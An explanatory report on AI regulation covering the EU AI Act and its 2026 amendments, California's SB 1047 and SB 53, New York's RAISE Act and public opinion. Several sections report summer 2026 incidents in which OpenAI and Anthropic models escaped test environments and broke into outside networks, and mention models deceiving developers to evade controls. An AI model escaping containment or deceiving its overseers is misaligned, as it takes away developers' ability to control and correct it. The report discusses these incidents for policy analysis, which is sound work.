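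High-risk AI systems go through a similar procedure. The maker of CV-sorting software, for example, has to manage the risk of unfair decisions, check the quality of its data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses come next, and the bottom level covers the many systems that pose little or no risk.

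The GDPR covers an organisation whenever it handles personal data, including during research. The AI Act follows product safety law, which mostly applies once a product goes on the market, so it largely exempts research and testing before that point. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for a breach, while the AI Act does not. Under the AI Act, a job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system can complain to an authority and ask the employer for an explanation, but would need to rely on another law to sue.

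### The first draft and ChatGPT

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by their intended purpose. This worked for exam-marking software but not for a general-purpose AI model, which can mark exams, write computer code and give medical advice without its developer having to choose among these purposes. The draft contained no specific rules for such models.

Member states began discussing the gap in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, their ministers agreed in the Council to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to work out the details. The idea predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only six days earlier, but the release made the issue urgent. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a much stricter text. Developers of what it called "foundation models" would have to test for risks to health,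 safety, fundamental rights and democracy, reduce those risks, and register their models before release.

When ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, the Parliament was already considering a bill on it, just as it was already considering the GDPR when Edward Snowden's leaks appeared. Members could therefore respond with an amendment. A new law would have taken far longer, since the Council had taken nearly 20 months to reach a position on the Commission's proposal.

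### Three governments object

By October 2023, negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were moving towards strict duties for only the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding duties on any model. They proposed in a joint paper that developers publish "model cards" describing what a model can do and how its developer has tested it. Developers would also follow a code of conduct, which would carry no penalties at first. The three countries wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

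France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, warned that the law could kill the company. European governments had found it easy to be strict when the costs fell mostly on American firms, as they did under the GDPR, but this law might impose duties on their own firms.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the law. A blocking minority in the Council requires at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three have about 47%.

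They may have held back because most governments wanted at least some of the law, and if talks had failed in December, it might not have passed before the European elections of June 2024. The boardroom crisis at OpenAI that November also made self-regulation harder to defend. Brando Benifei, one of the two members steering the law through the Parliament, said Sam Altman's dismissal showed why Europe could not rely on voluntary promises.

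Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. The table sets out the main trades.

| | The Parliament wanted | Governments wanted | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose models** | Safety duties for all foundation models | France, Germany and Italy: a code of conduct without penalties at first | Documentation duties for nearly all; safety duties for the most powerful |
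| **Live facial recognition by police in public places** | A complete ban | Exceptions for police work | A ban with exceptions, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
| **Emotion recognition** | A ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | No ban | A ban at work and in education |
| **Assessing effects on people's rights** | A duty for nearly all users of high-risk systems | No such duty | A duty for public bodies and some companies, such as banks and insurers |

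France, Germany and Italy lost the argument over binding duties but reduced the number of developers that would face the strictest ones. The threshold that negotiators set probably covered OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time but not Mistral's models. Negotiators also restored the code as a way for developers to show that they comply with the law. The Parliament gave up most of its demands on policing. All 27 governments endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, the Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March, and it entered into force on 1 August.

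The three governments were right that the harm an AI model does often depends on how people use it. A hospital that installs a chatbot knows more about its patients than the chatbot's developer does. But the hospital cannot retrain a model that deceives people. Rules on uses would also not have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during the developers' own tests, with no customer involved.

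### What developers of general-purpose models must do

The Act puts four basic duties on developers of general-purpose models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). They must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under an open licence can skip some of the documentation.

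Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, even if they release the model under an open licence. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The Commission's examples of systemic risk, which Fortune (2026) quotes, include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Safety researchers have worried about similar dangers for years.

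The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With twice as many parameters, it would need about 1.8 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

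The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, but it is a crude measure of danger. Better training methods can make a model below the threshold as capable as an older one above it, and a developer can improve a model after training by giving it more time to reason. The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, a developer can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding it, and the Commission can change the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a reporting threshold ten times higher, so fewer developers had to report.

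### The code of practice

The Act states the duties on models in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. These developers are expected to write down in advance what level of risk they will accept, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

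OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

Mistral signed even though France had fought binding duties partly on its behalf. Once the duties became law, a developer gained more from knowing what the Commission expected than from refusing to sign. However, the code offers less protection than a product standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, explains in its preamble that signing a code does not create a presumption of compliance. Developers can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but the Commission can still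 decide that a signatory has broken the law.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed this amending law in November 2025 as part of the package that would also loosen the GDPR. According to the European Parliament (2026), members adopted their amendments on 26 March and on 16 June approved the text they had agreed with the Council. Mondaq reports that a dispute over AI in products already covered by their own safety laws had held up the deal in April, while the August deadline put pressure on everyone to finish. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the EU published the law on 24 July and that it took effect three days later.

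| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale** | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| **Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material** | None | 2 December 2026 |
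| **Duties on new general-purpose models** | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The new ban covers apps built to "undress" people in photographs. It also covers a general image generator if users can predictably and repeatedly get such material from it and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

The amendments also give more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For those systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company refuses to cooperate. National authorities still supervise some areas, including banking and law enforcement. Central supervision makes enforcement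 much less dependent on Ireland's regulator than it is under the GDPR.

### A retreat or a practical delay?

The European Parliament and Council said they set new dates because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Makers of CV-sorting software, for example, would have had to prove that they met requirements without the standards that define how to meet them. Large companies could have paid lawyers to guess how to comply, but smaller ones could not easily have afforded this. The treatment of general-purpose models supports this explanation, because the EU had a finished code for them and left the duties for them unchanged.

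The delay also suited companies that had campaigned for one. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause the same week, but four months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Officials were also partly responsible for the delay. Member states that had been slow to appoint their authorities voted for it partly because those authorities were not ready, and the Commission's own guidance was among the documents that were late.

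Several changes have little to do with late standards. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some systems out of the high-risk category. Machinery is now mostly outside the Act, although the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

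The delay also has a lasting effect because of an exemption for older systems. A company that starts selling a CV-sorting system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it changes the system significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply.

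Lawmakers resisted parts of the Commission's draft. The draft would have dropped the duty to register systems whose makers claim an exception from the high-risk rules, but the final law keeps a shorter version of that duty. The Commission also wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on when it judged the standards ready. The Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead, but chose the latest ones the draft would have allowed.

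The practical reading explains the new dates fairly well, but the retreat reading better explains the other cuts. The EU kept the duties on the most powerful models, which fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. The high-risk duties fall on thousands of businesses across Europe, which can complain to their own governments. Under Wilson's classification, the small group of developers should resist more strongly, but foreign companies have fewer allies in the Council. If Europe had more frontier developers of its own, the duties on models might have been harder to keep.

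### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale in the EU. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with €2 billion for a serious breach of the GDPR. It is hard to see why failing to control a dangerous model should carry a lower maximum fine than misusing personal data, although the power to keep a model off the market may worry developers more than either fine.

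The powers matter partly because the Commission previously had to ask for access. Earlier in 2026 it was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic over access to their models, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the more difficult of the two. The Commission can now demand access, but it has few staff to use it. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

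The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on the 26th. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. In another, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

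Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office has since added a complaint tool, a whistleblower channel and a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. It also draws on a panel of 60 scientific experts, including Yoshua Bengio.

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public learned of them, an official said in a report on Euronext. In October, the AI Office sent both companies requests about the incidents. Its questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe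 va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The incidents happened during testing, which product safety law largely does not regulate. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, and some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

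The Commission's second argument is that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A developer that let a model reach the internet by mistake may have failed in that duty, regardless of the research exemption. The exemption is also weaker for a model already on sale, and Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, then the company's flagship. The developers could reply that lawmakers would not have exempted testing if they had meant to regulate it through another article. If the Commission loses, it could penalise a developer for a weak risk assessment once a model is released, but would have little power over accidents before release, when frontier models may be least controlled.

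Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign and research organisations ask the Commission to use all its enforcement powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed it. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on how much computation a model used. Otherwise, a developer could keep its model below the threshold for those duties by understating its computation.

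People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* warns that the cases could increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission may also be reluctant to begin with a case it could lose in court. If it fines either company, that company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which could then rule on how far the Act applies to testing.

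## What was given up to pass binding AI rules outside the EU?

American supporters of binding AI rules gave up most of the provisions that would have let a state keep a dangerous model off the market or heavily punish its developer. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers do not need approval to release a model. Several other attempts failed or were weakened. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, a bill in Utah failed after the White House objected, and Canada's bill lapsed when a session of Parliament ended.

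### What SB 1047 would have required

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The compute threshold was ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill was aimed at models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

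AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety plan detailed enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

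Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's audit rules and any change to the compute threshold.

The bill also made developers liable for harm. They had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a standard courts already use in negligence cases. If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, the Attorney General could seek damages and a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

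The bill's supporters included AI safety groups, youth campaigners and, as Leicht notes, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Meta also opposed it. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told legislators that the bill would harm the open models that start-ups rely on and would "rely on standards that do not exist". Wiener made substantial concessions as the bill went through the legislature, but Leicht observes that most of its vocal critics continued to oppose it.

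The bill still passed easily, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

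A year later, Newsom signed a law that uses the same compute threshold and excludes smaller companies from its main duties, so his objection to regulating by size cannot have been decisive on its own. One possible explanation is that a badly aimed rule does less damage when it requires little of companies. Newsom also wrote in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the state had a lot to lose if developers found its rules too expensive.

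California's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly. Its supporters therefore needed to win over the governor.

### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group of experts on frontier models. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers would disclose how they managed risks, the state would collect incident reports, and outsiders would check some of the companies' claims.

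Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill still included yearly audits, although they would not begin until 2030 because there were too few AI auditors. By September, the bill no longer included the audits or the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covered. Wiener also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

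One change made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The final version lowered the casualty threshold to 50 people.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the law as it appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

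| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to stop every copy it controls | No duty | Dropped |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban | Dropped |
| **Reasonable care** | A legal duty, with damages for harm | Developer must follow its own published plan | Dropped |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
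| **New regulator** | Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices | Dropped |
| **Computing providers** | Must identify large customers | No duty | Dropped |
| **Fines** | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Reduced |
| **Safety plan** | Written and published | Written and published by the largest developers | Kept |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Kept, mostly slower |
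| **Whistleblowers** | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on serious risks | Kept, but narrower |
| **Report on each new model** | None for the public | Published on or before release | Added |
| **Risks from internal use** | No regular summaries | Confidential summaries to the state, usually every three months | Added |

Under SB 53, the largest developers decide what goes into their safety plans but can be fined for breaking them. If the law had been in force in 2023, a precise promise in such a plan to give a safety team 20% of the company's computing power might have been enforceable. However, a developer can revise its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep the plan vague from the start, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason to.

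### What did the concessions achieve?

The concessions secured the governor's signature but seem to have won few extra votes. The Senate unanimously approved an early version of SB 53 that was mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing centre. After Wiener added the duties on developers, the Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The vote on SB 1047 was almost the same, so most senators were apparently willing to vote for either bill.

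The concessions did not satisfy the trade associations either. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

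Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that it already published a safety plan and reports on its models, as did several rivals, and that a law would stop competitors from cutting back on disclosure to save time. It also welcomed that SB 53 left out the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The law would place little burden on Anthropic, so self-interest and concern for safety both favored supporting it.

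Supporters cited the working group report's case for transparency, while the Chamber of Commerce cited its warning against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. Wiener kept and raised the size threshold. He also dropped the audits, even though the report had emphasised independent evaluation. The report made it easier for Newsom to sign a frontier AI law, but bargaining decided many of the details.

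### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul could have vetoed it, but unlike Newsom, she could also negotiate changes after both chambers had passed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a New York governor can negotiate these "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders and a bill's sponsors, then sign the original on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it.

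Hochul first offered to replace the bill's text with a near copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). The talks seemed to stall because she treated this as her best offer and legislators would not accept it. The legislators eventually won some provisions back, and she signed the bill on 19 December. She said in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

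| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the strictest duties** | Developers that meet a test based on computing | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| **Safety plan** | Published before release | Published, but not necessarily before release |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
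| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **Maximum fines** | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **New state office** | None | An office to monitor AI development |

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describe most of these changes. Some safety advocates said the changes considerably weakened the act, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The new office is still a gain over SB 53, which left the work to officials who already had other jobs. The 72-hour deadline also means that New York gets its information sooner than California does in most cases.

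California's compromise probably made it harder to pass anything much stricter in New York. Hochul could offer a text that another Democratic governor had already signed and that developers would have to follow in California from January 2026. Companies operating in both states could also argue that a second set of rules would cost them money without making anyone safer.

Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not yet enforce it in early December 2026. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that individuals will not be able to sue under the act and that only the Attorney General can seek fines. The US Justice Department could still challenge the act as part of the Trump administration's campaign against state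 AI laws.

### Can a later law be stricter?

The most important test so far of whether dropped provisions can be revived is Illinois's SB 315 of 2026, which includes the independent audits that California had removed from SB 53. California also returned to AI audits in its 2026 legislation. Supporters of stricter rules can therefore try again with a provision that failed once, although a shutdown duty or a ban on dangerous releases may not be as easy to revive.

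Audits are a natural provision to restore because they build on disclosure. Once a developer has published a safety plan, an auditor can check whether staff ran the promised tests and whether the results match the company's public claims. A developer that already follows its plan should object less to an audit than to a new technical standard or the risk of a large damages claim.

Laws that require independent audits can differ greatly in strictness, depending on what the auditor checks. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have had auditors check whether developers followed their own safety plans, so a developer could have passed by following a very weak plan. SB 1047 would have gone further by having auditors judge whether developers had met the bill's legal duties, including reasonable care.

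### Reversals in Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations, and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May 2026, before the original duties took effect.

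The delay was meant to give businesses time to prepare, but it also gave opponents time to get the law changed. Opponents did not have to defend an existing system or persuade anyone to give up a protection they were already using. The act would have affected many ordinary businesses, as would the recruitment and credit-scoring rules that the EU postponed that summer. SB 53, by contrast, affects only a few companies, and most of its requirements are cheap to meet.

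Utah's HB 286 had more in common with SB 53. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia wrote the bill, which called for published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. It used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It also called for large developers to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

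On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

The White House has no formal power over a state bill, so a count of Utah's veto players would not have included it. But Republican legislators had good reason not to defy a Republican president over a bill that few voters had heard of. Fiefia could not win over the White House with concessions, the way Wiener had with Newsom, because it was not asking for a weaker bill. In other states too, concessions work only when an opponent objects to the terms of a law rather than to the state having one.

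### Canada and South Korea

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never came to a final vote. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue for the worst offences. But it let the government decide later which systems counted as high-impact, which left businesses unsure whether they would be covered and campaigners unsure whom it would protect. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the session of Parliament ended. Its supporters had run out of time, which Majone describes as one of the scarce political resources.

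South Korea passed its AI framework act by asking less of companies and offering support to the AI industry. The act, adopted in December 2024 and in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to take extra precautions in areas such as medicine and hiring. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with $1 million in California, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A Korean fine would have little effect on a large developer, although officials can also order a company to correct a violation.

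### Which provisions survive?

The provisions that survive best in American bills on frontier models are published safety plans, incident reports and, in most cases, whistleblower protections. All three appear in SB 1047, SB 53 and Utah's HB 286, and New York kept the first two.

Publication requirements survive because they place little burden on the leading developers. SB 53 states that the major companies had already begun publishing safety plans voluntarily, but their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. The law makes it harder for them to stop publishing and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

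Companies have to file incident reports only when something goes wrong, and even business groups accepted the requirement in principle. In their letter to the committee, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies mainly objected to the 15-day deadline, because a company may not know all the facts by then.

Whistleblower protection has sympathetic supporters, including the current and former OpenAI employees who published an open letter in June 2024 calling on AI companies to be more open about risks. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on serious risks from reporting a danger to the Attorney General. This would help with exit agreements like the ones OpenAI used, but it does not cover employees who go to the press or contracted outside testers.

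Liability, release bans and shutdown duties have been much less successful. All of these provisions could cost a developer a great deal of money or keep a product off the market, so companies had strong reasons to fight them. None of these bills would have required a developer to hold a licence, and the nearest equivalent was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### Were the dropped provisions harmful or premature?

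Opponents had good arguments against some of what was given up. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have relied partly on comparing its safety plan with those of companies with similar models. The first developer to build a model with a new and dangerous ability would have had no such companies to be compared with. Sherman's complaint about missing standards therefore had some merit, although a developer can also use the lack of standards to argue against ever having a rule.

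The objection about open models was also serious. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and alter it. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against harm from altered copies as well as from the original. Someone else would have become responsible only after retraining a copy with a large amount of computing power. A company like Meta could therefore have been held responsible for a modification it couldn't prevent. The usual reply is that developers should consider this before publishing a model they can never recall, but the rule might have discouraged them from publishing useful models too.

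Leicht thought the campaign for binding rules had come too early. In his view, it had created organised opponents and damaged advocates' credibility, for example by leaving some officials with an exaggerated idea of how soon AI might help people create dangerous pathogens. He acknowledged that his case would be weaker if AI could become very dangerous without a clear warning first. The warnings have since become more concrete, most clearly with the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of summer 2026. This suggests that some of SB 1047's duties were early rather than misguided.

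The case against the shutdown duty is the weakest. The duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so it did not require companies that published open models to do the impossible. Developers presumably want to be able to stop their own systems anyway. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 require developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the final law does not include even that requirement.

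### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the public can judge only part of how it is working. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its safety plan and a report on each new model, but incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are confidential. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymous summaries of incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

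The final round of bargaining over SB 53 widened a gap in its reporting rules, which the incidents of summer 2026 exposed. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer may therefore not have to report a model that breaks into another company's network without hurting anyone. The July 2025 version of the bill would also have covered a loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly still, and could have covered a model that acted without a user's request if this increased the risk of critical harm.

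SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a criminal group stole the weights of a dangerous model, the developer might not have to tell California until somebody got hurt.

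## Do voters or industry money set the limits?

Neither voters nor industry money has set the limits alone. In 2025, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted AI safety rules, but few seem to have chosen candidates on that basis, so politicians could ignore them at little risk. In 2026, groups funded by AI executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections, but most of the candidates they backed in close races lost. Anger about data centres changed politicians' behaviour more visibly than polls or money did, though voters who object to data centres aren't necessarily worried about frontier models.

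### What the polls asked

In an often-quoted result from a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Support for maintaining rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans and independents. The interviews took place between 25 April and 5 May, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*.

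The question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about criminals stealing personal data would also have chosen the rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of US leadership at six or more out of ten. But when pollsters make people choose between leadership and regulation, most still prefer regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 favoured stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025. They took seriously the argument that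 regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still backed five proposals for regulating AI.

A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between whole packages of policies, gives a better idea of their priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, Britain, China and India. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals that put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Relying on government rather than companies added only about three points, and for AI in the workplace people had no clear preference for either. People seem to care much more about the aim of the rules than about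 who sets them, which leaves companies room to offer voluntary promises instead of government rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not test research funding or a safety institute. The closest comparison of all three instruments in one sample comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), an online survey of 1,228 Americans from 19 to 21 January 2025. The table shows three questions that used the same support-or-oppose format.

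| | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A foundation to raise private money for the standards agency NIST** | 43% | 18% | 39% |
| **A law to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent** | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| **Mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI** | 68% | 9% | 23% |

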